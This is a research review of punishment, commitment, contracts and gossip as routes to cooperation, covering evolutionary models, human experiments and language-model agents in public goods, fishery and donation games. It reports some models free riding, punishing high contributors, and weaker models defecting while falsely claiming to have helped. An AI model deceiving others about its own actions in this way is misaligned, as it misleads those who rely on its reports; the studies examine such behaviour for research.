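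When agreements cost little to arrange, commitment produced a lot of cooperation with moderate compensation (δ = 4 in the main examples, with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1). Punishment at an equally small cost had to impose a loss of about 14 to produce as much cooperation. When the cost was higher, punishment did better, because commitment free riders replaced proposers but punishers could still fine them.

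Much of the gap comes from how each strategy gets started. A lone punisher among defectors loses *c* in every meeting and then pays *k* as well. Punishers earn more than defectors only once their share of the population exceeds

$$\frac{c+k}{F+k}$$

With *c* = 1 and *k* = 0.25, that share is 29 percent when *F* is 4 and 9 percent when *F* is 14, so punishers keep spreading more easily as punishment gets heavier. A lone proposer among defectors breaks even, so it doesn't need a minimum number of allies, and a larger δ hardly helps it.

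Established punishers have an advantage, though, because when everyone cooperates they have nobody to punish and earn as much as unconditional cooperators. A cooperative group of proposers still pays for agreements in every meeting. "Equally small cost" therefore means an equal cost per use. The comparison also assumes that punishers monitor for free.

### The comparison with imperfect detection

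*A synergy of costly punishment and commitment in cooperation dilemmas* (Han and Lenaerts, 2016) compares the payoffs of both strategies, assuming that every defection is detected. The calculation below extends their model to the case where the victim detects a defection only with probability *q*.

A punisher earns *b* − *c* with another punisher and −*c* − *qk* with a defector. A defector earns *b* − *qF* with a punisher and nothing with another defector. Under the half-and-half test, punishers are risk-dominant if

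$$(b-c)+(-c-qk) > (b-qF)+0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q(F-k) > 2c$$

For proposers facing fake committers, the average compensation *q*δ replaces δ in the earlier condition, as Han and colleagues also suggest:

$$q\delta > c+\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon$$

If each punisher also raises false alarms, wrongly punishing a cooperator with probability *f*, two punishers who meet each lose *f*(*F* + *k*), and their condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*F* > 2*c* + (*q* + *f*)*k*. The table uses *c* = 1 and *k* = ε = 0.25.

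| Detection probability *q* | Smallest fine *F*, no false alarms | Smallest fine *F* if *f* = 0.05 | Smallest compensation δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 2.25 | 2.38 | 1.19 |
| 0.50 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 2.38 |
| 0.25 | 8.25 | 10.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.10 | 20.25 | 40.75 | 11.88 |

Without false alarms, the compensation is 41 to 47 percent smaller than the fine, but both grow roughly in proportion to 1/*q*. If *b* is 4 and the proposer detects one breach in ten, a fake committer has to be able to pay about four times what each of two cooperators earns in a meeting.

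Proposers have a lower threshold largely because they receive the compensation, and less because the parties agree in advance. Compensation counts twice in the test, since the cheat loses it and the proposer gains it, while a fine only hurts the cheat. If punishers could keep the fines they imposed, they would need *F* to exceed *c*/*q* + *k*/2, or 1.13 at *q* = 1, which is slightly less than proposers need. If a third party kept the compensation, proposers would need 2.38 at *q* = 1, slightly more than punishers need when they don't keep the fines. The agreement itself leads open defectors to identify themselves by refusing it.

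Compensation also explains why the last column doesn't depend on *f*, since proposers who wrongly claim compensation from each other break even on average. An honest agent that accepts offers but never makes them would lose *f*δ in each meeting, or about 0.59 in the bottom row. Proposers profit from these mistakes, so they have no reason to correct them and might even invent breaches, which is why someone other than the proposer should probably decide whether a breach took place.

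Mistakes are simply a loss for punishers. In Han and colleagues' game, two cooperating punishers gain 1 each. If the false-alarm rate were 5 percent and the fine were 14, the amount punishment needed to match commitment, each would lose 0.71 of that gain.

### Agents that use both remedies

Punishment and commitment each work against a strategy that the other handles poorly. Commitment free riders never owe a proposer compensation, but punishers can fine them. Fake committers are easier to deter with compensation than with fines.

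Han and Lenaerts therefore study an agent that proposes a commitment in a randomly chosen share *z* of its meetings and acts as a punisher in the rest. They assume that commitment and punishment have the same cost and impose the same loss. In one example, *b* = 2, *c* = 1, the cost ε is 0.75 and the loss is 5. An agent that always proposes can't beat commitment free riders, because ε would have to be below 0.67. An agent that sometimes punishes passes the half-and-half test against all three defecting strategies if it proposes in fewer than about 94 percent of its meetings.

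In the simulations, the combined strategy was more common than either pure strategy over a wide range of *z*. Its advantage was largest when agreements were expensive and the loss reached a certain level, where it was sometimes more than twice as common as the better pure strategy. As the loss grew, the best mix contained more punishment.

Partial monitoring removes much of this benefit. With the same payoffs and a detection probability of 0.5, the agent passes all three tests only if it proposes in fewer than about 23 percent of its meetings. At *q* = 0.25, no mix passes unless the loss rises from 5 to more than 8.75. The cause is again the commitment free rider, since only the punishing half of the strategy can deter it, and punishment depends on detecting its defections.

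The agent also chooses between its remedies without knowing anything about its partner. Han and Lenaerts expect that an agent able to recognise what kind of free rider it faces would do better, but they don't model one.

### Commitments against antisocial punishment

These comparisons leave out agents that punish cooperators. Han (2016), in *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation through Prior Commitments*, includes such agents and finds that punishment alone then fails almost completely.

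In one example, punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3, with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1 (assuming that a minus sign is missing from the printed payoffs). When a punisher meets an antisocial punisher, they punish each other and both lose 4, so the antisocial punisher, which defects, keeps the lead of 5 it would have had without punishment. Defectors and antisocial punishers together prevailed 99 percent of the time.

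Han then lets agents propose commitments as well, with an arrangement cost of 1 and a compensation of 3. Cooperative strategies now prevailed 81 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when agents could use commitments but not punishment. Surprisingly, the most successful strategy was ordinary punishment, at 66 percent. It got there in stages:

1. Proposers spread among antisocial punishers, who refuse their offers and so have nobody to punish.
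2. Punishers spread among proposers, because they accept every offer and cooperate without ever paying to arrange an agreement.
3. Once punishers are common, defectors and antisocial punishers who appear among them lose more in fines than they gain.

Proposers therefore allow punishers to spread, which punishers could not have done by themselves. The punishers are second-order free riders on the agreements, but their free riding helps here because they can protect cooperation without the agreements.

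Han repeated the analysis with 10,000 random combinations of benefits, costs and penalties.

| Available remedies | Average cooperation | Combinations with more than 50% cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punishment, including antisocial punishment | 8% | 0% |
| Commitment | 41% | 45% |
| Both | 65% | 75% |

The middle row has no punishment of any kind, so it doesn't show how commitments alone would fare against antisocial punishers. The bottom row does include them.

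The result depends on two conditions that a group sharing a resource may not meet. First, detection has to be good enough for step 3. In Han's example, a lone defector among punishers gains 1 and loses an average of 3*q* in fines, so it earns more than the punishers if *q* is below one third. Second, agents have to be able to avoid one another. In the model, an antisocial punisher cannot harm an agent that declines to play, but if the two shared an API, the punisher could still flood the service with requests.

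Han presents commitments as an alternative to reputation for large populations in which agents can't track what others have done. That seems right for the offer and the refusal, but compensation still depends on detecting breaches.

### Rewarding compliance or punishing breach

In Han's model of institutional incentives, rewarding agents that kept an agreement produced more cooperation than punishing those that broke it, if the budget was sufficient. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) ask in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* whether this also holds when two firms do best by making different choices.

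Each firm adopts either a new or an old technology. If both pick the same one, they compete for the same customers. The study uses two sets of payoffs:

| | Both choose new | One chooses new, the other old | Both choose old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game 1 | 2 each | 5 and 1 | 0 each |
| Game 2 | 0.5 each | 2 and 1 | 0 each |

The firms can commit to choosing different technologies, and the one with the new technology then compensates the other so that both end up with the same amount. In Game 1, a firm earns more with the new technology whatever its rival does, so the game is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma, although Ogbo and colleagues describe its incentives to coordinate as strong. In Game 2, each firm prefers the technology its rival doesn't choose, even without an agreement.

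When the institution spent its whole budget on compliance, rewards led to more coordination than punishment at every budget size, especially in Game 2. When it also paid firms for joining an agreement, the results were mixed. In Game 1, punishment was often ahead, by up to about 7.5 percentage points. In Game 2, rewards were ahead by up to 31 points, but punishment led by 11 at one division of the budget. So the abstract's claim that rewards do "consistently" better is too strong.

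Paying firms to join didn't always help. In Game 1, with a budget of 1 per firm, coordination under rewards fell steadily as more of the budget went to paying firms to join. In Game 2, coordination under rewards stayed high until about 90 percent of the budget was spent this way. Punishment worked best in Game 2 when about 60 percent of the budget went to rewarding firms for joining.

Both this model and Han's assume that a unit of budget changes an agent's payoff by the same amount whether the institution uses it to reward or to punish. This assumption favors rewards when nearly everyone keeps the agreement, because an institution that only punishes would then spend almost nothing and could save the money to punish the few violators much more heavily. Rewards are more attractive if an institution has money to spend anyway, or if agents would otherwise not join.

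### Committing to punish the whole group

Groups that can't tell who broke an agreement could still agree to punish everyone when someone breaks it. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, by Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023), tested this with 316 people in groups of four that stayed together for 50 rounds.

In each round, players received 10 tokens they had to keep and 20 they could keep or contribute. Every contribution gave each of the four members 10 tokens. Players earned 30 each if nobody contributed and 50 if everyone did, but each could gain 10 by keeping the 20 tokens. Players saw the exact total contributed, but their information about each of the others was right only 60 percent of the time. A contributor looked like a free rider 40 percent of the time, so *q* was 0.6 and *f* was 0.4. Different players could also receive different information about the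 same person.

In some groups, players could pay 5 tokens to take 15 from another player. Even if all three others always punish a player who looks like a free rider, free riding adds an average of only 3 × 15 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 9 tokens to that player's fines, less than the 10 it gains. The designers chose this level of noise so that individual punishment could not make it worthwhile for everyone to contribute.

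Other groups could punish all four members at once, taking 20 from each. They needed to know only the total to do this. Some groups decided whether to punish after seeing the results, while others committed in advance. When groups committed to collective punishment, each player said beforehand whether everyone should lose 20 if anyone failed to contribute. The computer picked one player's answer at random, announced it and applied it automatically.

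| Type of punishment | When players decided | Contributions in the last 10 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 34% |
| Individual | After contributing | 29% |
| Individual | Before contributing | 50% |
| Whole group | After contributing | 30% |
| Whole group | Before contributing | 62% |

The paper's text gives 66 percent instead of 62 for the last row, but the ranking is the same with either figure. Collective punishment had no effect without commitment. Commitment also helped under individual punishment, even though the expected fines were too low to make contributing profitable, so players may have been responding to more than the fines.

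In groups that could commit to collective punishment, 81 percent of players contributed when the rule was in force and 43 percent when it wasn't. More cooperative groups voted for the rule more often, which could explain some of the difference. Because the computer chose whose vote counted, Duell and colleagues could compare groups with equal support for the rule. With two votes in favour, 76 percent of players contributed with the rule and 43 percent without it. With three votes, the figures were 92 and 56 percent. With only one vote, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Those groups also earned slightly less with the rule, because they kept triggering the punishment.

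The benefits of committing to collective punishment took time to appear. Over all 50 rounds, groups that could commit to it earned 38.8 tokens per player per round, slightly less than the 40.0 earned by groups without any punishment. In the last ten rounds, groups that could commit earned 40.0 and groups without punishment earned 36.8, though this difference is only weakly significant. A group that expects to stay together for a long time has more reason to accept collective punishment.

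The rule also depends on members not failing by accident. If each of four members failed to contribute 5 percent of the time because of a fault, everyone would be punished in about 19 percent of rounds and lose an average of 3.7 tokens a round. A spiteful member could do far more damage by keeping its 20 tokens, which would lose it 10 on balance but make each of the other three lose 30. Individual commitments don't give antisocial agents this way to hurt others more than themselves.

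The commitment was also not fully voluntary. One randomly chosen player decided for all four, so a player who had voted against the rule could still be bound by it. This setup doesn't test whether players would join such a scheme if each could stay out.

### Races between AI developers

Being able to decline matters most when the behaviour that others want to punish is sometimes worthwhile. Suppose two AI developers can each work safely or quickly, and quick work carries some chance of an accident that wipes out the developer's earnings. If both work safely, each earns 10. If both work quickly and there is no accident, each earns 15. If only one works quickly and there is no accident, it earns 24 and the other earns 1.

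If the chance of an accident is 50 percent, two quick developers expect a payoff of only 7.5 each, but each still does better by working quickly, whatever the other does. A fine of 15 for quick work solves this by making both work safely. If the chance is only 10 percent, two quick developers expect 13.5 each, and the same fine makes them work safely and lowers their payoff to 10 each.

Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira (2022) call this kind of loss over-regulation in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model of a short race, sanctioning all risky work can lead to worse outcomes for society. They propose letting developers choose whether to make a binding agreement to work safely, and sanctioning only those that break it. In the example, developers would want an agreement at a 50 percent risk but would not need one at 10 percent.

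The proposal assumes that other developers or an institution can enforce the agreements. At a 50 percent risk, a developer that secretly breaks an agreement expects a payoff of 12 instead of 10. If others detect only a quarter of breaches, the penalty must exceed 8 to deter them. The developers in the example also bear all of the risk. If an accident would harm other people too, two developers might decline an agreement that everyone else would want them to make.

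## AI agents that can punish one another

Punishers in evolutionary models follow fixed strategies, whereas a language model with the same options chooses in every round whether to punish, whom to punish and how to react when punished. Researchers have begun to test how such agents behave, mostly in games that economists designed for people.

### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents running the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between two groups and then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, which had a multiplier of 1.6. Members of only one group could then spend up to 20 more tokens to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1.

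Agents saw what everyone had contributed, so they knew who was free riding (*q* = 1 and *f* = 0). But they couldn't build reputations, because their identifying labels changed every round.

A little punishment is enough to deter free riders in this game. When all seven agents are in the same group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens ends up 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them, because contributing would have returned only 4.6. If the other six agents each spend one token to punish it, it loses 18 tokens, more than it gained.

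| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Free riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
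| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Three of them often free rode: o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort. The evidence is firmest for o1-mini, whose contributions collapsed over the 15 rounds, because the figures for the other two come from a single run each. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed about half its tokens whatever happened. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025.

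In the human experiment that this one follows, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished 1.66 times for every reward, but every language model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens, including the one spent on it. GPT-4o's agents almost never punished, and they earned more than Llama's even though they contributed 5 fewer tokens.

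Agents would earn 52 each if everyone contributed and 40 if nobody contributed or punished. At high effort, o3-mini agents contributed enough to earn about 47.5 each before punishment, but they ended up with 37, so punishment apparently lost them more than they gained by contributing. The students in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment did similarly badly under regular punishment, although their records, unlike the agents', contained mistakes.

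Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that only the group with sanctions received the extra 20 tokens, which would be a good reason to join it. But the payoffs they report are possible only if the other group received the tokens too.

The experiment doesn't show whether sanctions raised contributions, because every agent could always choose either group. Models that joined the group with sanctions tended to earn more, but an agent that intends to contribute anyway may be more willing to join it. o3-mini at medium effort always joined that group but didn't contribute much more than half.

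### Punishing the wrong agents

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) measured the effect of punishment by having six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, play a game with and without it. Groups of four agents played ten rounds together, and each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every agent in the group. In the punishment condition, agents then saw what the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to 10 points. Each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

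The human figures in the table come from published experiments. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each additional token it contributed, so a positive number means agents that contributed more were punished more.

| Players | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
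| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 | – |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors most, even though all agents could see each other's contributions. With these models, larger fines would only have made contributing less attractive. Only the 32B model clearly targeted low contributors for punishment, and its contributions still fell slightly.

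When people punish cooperators, they may be retaliating against those who punished them. Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. The 1.5B and 14B models already singled out high contributors for punishment in the first round, before any agent had a reason to retaliate. The 7B model started by punishing low contributors and only later switched to punishing high contributors.

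The agents also seem to have adjusted little to the fines or to other experience in the game, which would keep fines from deterring them. If the last column counts points, each additional token a 7B agent contributed led to about 1.6 tokens in fines, on top of the 0.6 tokens it lost by contributing. These agents still contributed 13.6 tokens in the last round. In the games without punishment, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size. Even when a prompt announced the final round, the 32B model nearly always contributed its usual amount.

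The contrast between people (+12) and the models (−2) is less dramatic than it looks. Without punishment, people had almost stopped contributing, so they had a lot of room to improve. The models were all already contributing at least 8 of 20 tokens, so none could have gained 12.2. This explains why they didn't gain as much as people, but not why their contributions fell.

The prompts may be a bigger problem. None of the instructions Teo prints from before the contribution stage mentions punishment. If agents in the punishment condition received the same instructions, they could learn about a fine only from lower earnings, whereas people in such experiments know the rules in advance. The study would then show little about how these models respond to the threat of a fine. Teo also warns that the software counted unreadable replies as no punishment, and that the targeting changed with the wording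 of the question. He regards the targeting as a secondary finding that others should try to replicate.

### Villagers who share a lake

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let agents punish one another while sharing a resource that can run out. The agents are ten villagers who fish from a lake. Each chooses how much effort to put in, and its catch depends on that effort and on how many fish are left. A villager has to eat a fixed amount a day and dies if its wealth falls below zero. After fishing, each may fine one other villager. The villagers also propose policies in ordinary language and vote for one to adopt. Nobody tells them how effort translates into long-term earnings.

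Gupta and colleagues list a fine of 10 and a cost to the punisher of 0, which removes the second-order free-rider problem.

Gupta and colleagues first ran the village with simple programs in place of language models. Each program picks one other villager at random and inspects it with some probability. If that villager's catch exceeds the group's limit, the program fines it with some probability. If both probabilities are one half, an overfishing villager is fined once every four rounds on average, which amounts to 2.5 units per round. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, the fish ran out sooner. When the fish grew back at a moderate rate, villages generally survived longer with larger fines. This fits Chen and Szolnoki's finding that a resource's survival depends on enforcement only when its growth rate is in a middle range.

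The language models could always punish, so their results don't show what punishment contributed. Gupta and colleagues told the models in the prompts that they observed every villager's effort and wealth, but elsewhere describe this information as a summary of a few randomly chosen villagers. Neither description includes hidden or misreported catches.

In a lake where fish grew back quickly, villages run by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often survived to the 50-round limit, while those run by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds. A run ended as soon as one villager starved, so fishing too little could end it as well as fishing too much. Some small models given altruistic starting instructions failed by fishing too little. Where fish grew back slowly, the smaller models' villages collapsed early whatever their starting instructions.

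In further tests with three of the models, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about others' success, or both. Villages with neither survived for an average of 16.2 rounds. Villages with only the vote survived for 27.1 rounds, or 38.2 if the villagers started with selfish instructions. The evidence for language models therefore suggests that agreeing on a common rule helps, but it does not show whether fines helped anyone keep to the rule.

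### Laws that agents write themselves

Agents that adopt a policy in words still have to decide what counts as breaking it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents wrote their rules as short computer programs, which then ran automatically. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish per round. After every harvest, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity.

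Laws went through four steps:

1. Agents discussed the situation, and each could propose a law.
2. Software tested the law on a copy of the fishery and reported what it would change.
3. The agents voted, with a majority needed to pass it.
4. An enacted law ran in every later round until the agents repealed or changed it.

Laws could cap catches, move savings between agents or remove a member. They could use data on every agent's catch, and the software automatically took back any catch above the cap. Breaking the cap was therefore certain to be detected, and no agent had to give up anything to punish another.

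The standard penalty would work badly under partial monitoring because it could take back at most the whole excess. That removes the gain from cheating only if the group always catches the cheat. An agent that takes 5 units too many and is caught nine times out of ten still keeps 0.5 units on average. To deter such an agent, the agents would have to write a law that also took some of its savings or threatened it with removal.

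Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, running each model five times in each condition. Agents without laws could still talk to one another.

| Fish available | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

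The improvement in the first row is promising but uncertain. Its *p*-value is 0.035, or 0.211 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. Five of the eight models did better with laws. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successful runs to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one.

The improvement may not come from greater restraint, since the agents overfished in 20.8 percent of rounds without laws and 19.8 percent with them. Many of their laws shared out savings or gave members other support, which could prevent starvation without reducing the total catch. Rehm didn't test laws without penalties, so the effect of penalties can't be separated from the effect of this support.

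When there were too few fish, the lake could eventually supply only 28 units a round to agents that needed 35, so even perfect obedience to a catch limit would not be enough. The group needed savings from earlier rounds or fewer members. Rehm counted a run as successful if the group removed members before anyone starved.

### Voting on whom to remove

Agents often proposed removing members but rarely agreed to it. Across all three fisheries, 35.4 percent of proposed catch caps passed. Only 1.6 percent of proposed laws passed when the test report named someone the law would remove. Some proposed laws delayed removal until a future crisis, so the report named nobody, and 7.1 percent of those passed.

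Rehm then took one such law, varied when the removal would happen and asked agents to vote on it again. They approved an immediate removal with a named victim 8.3 percent of the time and a delayed removal 54.7 percent. Most of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they hadn't overlooked it. Naming the voter as the future victim reduced support by 38.6 percentage points, while naming another agent reduced it by 5.5.

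These votes were mostly about reducing the number of agents to feed, and the agents removed under such laws had not necessarily cheated. Still, when punishment is decided by vote, agents may likewise accept a general penalty before they know whom it will affect, then vote against applying it to themselves. A law that runs automatically avoids the second vote, but if the monitor is faulty, it would also remove innocent members without a vote.

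The quality of the evidence also affected votes. In some prompts, Rehm stated that a removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The proposed law met none of these conditions, and Rehm's statement reduced support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points. Telling voters that the removed agent wouldn't survive reduced support by only 10 points.

When one agent could enact laws alone, every removal law passed, but only 15 percent of runs in the poorest fishery avoided starvation. Turning on the models' extended reasoning raised the figure to 27.5 percent, and so did starting with 100 units in a common treasury. All eleven groups that succeeded with extended reasoning had reduced their membership, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members. A group that can build up a reserve may therefore have less need to decide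 whom to exclude.

### Gossip about acts that others can't see

In all four experiments, accurate information about what agents did was available to the language models or their laws. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead studied agents that see only their own encounters. In each round of its donation game, one agent in a pair decides whether to help the other. Each then takes the opposite role with a new partner, and no pair meets twice. The recipient therefore can't reciprocate, but it can post a public message about what the donor did. Nobody can impose a fine, so the only penalty is that later donors may refuse to help.

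Zhu and colleagues first work out when self-interested agents could cooperate. Let γ be the value an agent places on a payoff one round from now, relative to the same payoff today. They prove the following:

- If everyone knows which round is the last, all agents defect, even if everyone sees every act.
- If the game has no end but only the donor and the recipient learn what happened, all agents defect.
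- If the game has no end and either everyone sees every act or recipients post public messages, cooperation can be stable when γ ≥ *c*/*b*.

The last condition follows from a donor's payoffs over two rounds. A donor that refuses to help saves *c* now. In the next round it is a recipient, and if others know about the refusal, it loses *b*, which is worth γ*b* today. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if γ*b* ≥ *c*. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, γ must be at least 0.25.

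Zhu and colleagues call this "imperfect public monitoring", but it is imperfect only because most agents hear about an act second-hand. In the example they use to explain the result, recipients report truthfully. Every defection then becomes public and no cooperator gets a bad report, so *q* is still 1 and *f* is still 0. The result shows that honest reports can replace direct observation, but not how many reports can be missing or false before cooperation breaks down. Zhu and colleagues also point out that universal defection remains stable, for instance if recipients lie or donors ignore what they read.

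False reports could do a lot of damage under the strategy in their example, in which donors refuse to help anyone who has ever defected. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.99, a cooperator who starts as a donor can expect a discounted total payoff of about 149. If each helpful act has a 5 percent chance of producing a false report that nobody corrects, this falls to about 40, even if all the other agents keep good records. Reports also have to show whether a donor refused a cooperator or a known defector. Otherwise, a donor who punishes a defector gets a bad record and would do better to help.

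### Which models cooperated

In the experiments, agents wrote their messages freely and chose from five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Each agent could read all the messages and remember its own encounters. The table shows how often donors helped in games without a fixed end, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
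| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model. The last three results varied widely between runs, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points, so they can't be ranked reliably. Judging by the scores Zhu and colleagues report, each agent made only four decisions as a donor, which is a limited test of cooperation in a game with no end.

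Gossip also raised earnings in an investment game and in a simulated market where sellers could deliver poor products. But in games with a known last round, reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, as theory predicts, while some other models kept cooperating.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives and aren't inherently less cooperative. This could explain some of the free riding in the earlier public goods experiment, where o1-mini's output cited its group's lack of sanctions as a justification for free riding. It doesn't explain why o3-mini kept contributing about half its tokens. Turning reasoning on or off also made little difference in DeepSeek-V3.1, which never cooperated without gossip and nearly always did with it in both modes.

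The models differed more in how they used gossip. When they saw a defection, reasoning models mostly criticised it, while the others mostly posted neutral comments. The wording seems to matter, because cooperation fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, unless they told the agents which number meant good. Even then, several models cooperated less than with written messages, perhaps because agents can't use a number to explain why a donor refused.

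### Liars and silent defectors

Agents sometimes praised defectors or criticised cooperators without being told to, but most models still cooperated at high rates. Zhu and colleagues also added deliberate troublemakers. One always defected and never posted anything. The other agents gradually stopped helping it, because any recipient it refused to help could report the refusal.

In a harder test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. The ordinary agents compared public messages with their own experience and gave less weight to accusations that didn't match it. An agent can only do this for partners it has met, so this becomes harder in a large population, where it hasn't met most of the others.

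Zhu and colleagues also let donors report on their own behaviour. Strong reasoning models mostly cooperated and told the truth. Some weaker models defected but claimed to have helped, which eventually reduced their earnings because recipients could contradict them.

These tests had one or two troublemakers and didn't vary the rate of false reports, so they don't show how many liars it takes to destroy cooperation. Posting a message was also free. People in Kamei and Nesterov's experiment mostly stopped reporting when they had to pay for it, and agents that pay for every token they write might do the same.

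## AI agents that can commit in advance

Fines and gossip respond to what an agent has already done. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave language models ways to bind themselves beforehand and compared these with repeated play and reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, which makes six configurations. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own points in four games:

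- The Prisoner's Dilemma is a donation game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, plus 1 point for each player whatever happens.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that number. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets 2 more than it, and the other gets 2 less than it. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other, until both name 2.
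- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.
- The public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5.

In the unmodified versions of these games, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated regularly, about half the time in the two-player games and a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

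### Contracts and mediators written by the agents

Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time. Under repetition, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and each agent saw its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also included the records of that partner's earlier partners.

The other two mechanisms were contracts and mediators, the third parties that act for players who delegate to them. The agents had to design these themselves:

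1. Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator.
2. Each agent approved as many of the proposals as it liked. The one with the most approvals won, and a random draw settled ties.
3. Each agent decided whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.
4. The agents played the game, and the software applied the contract's payments to whatever they did.

With a mediator, agents skipped the third step and could delegate their move when they played.

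A contract specified how many points, in whole numbers, a player paid to or received from the others for choosing each action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, making a defector pay 2 is enough to make cooperating better whatever the other player does. A lone defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 it would have earned by cooperating. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 it would get by defecting too. The payment goes to the other player, so it doesn't change the total number of points.

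### Scores before and after selection

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that agents earn 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The columns for individual games show the researchers' reported payoffs on this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Average | After replicator dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
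| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation at the settings used, so the differences come from how the models played. Contracts did better than mediators almost entirely because of the public goods game. Once three agents have signed a good contract, each does best by contributing, even if another makes a mistake. But a mediator that requires all three agents to delegate won't contribute for the other two if one stays out, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate.

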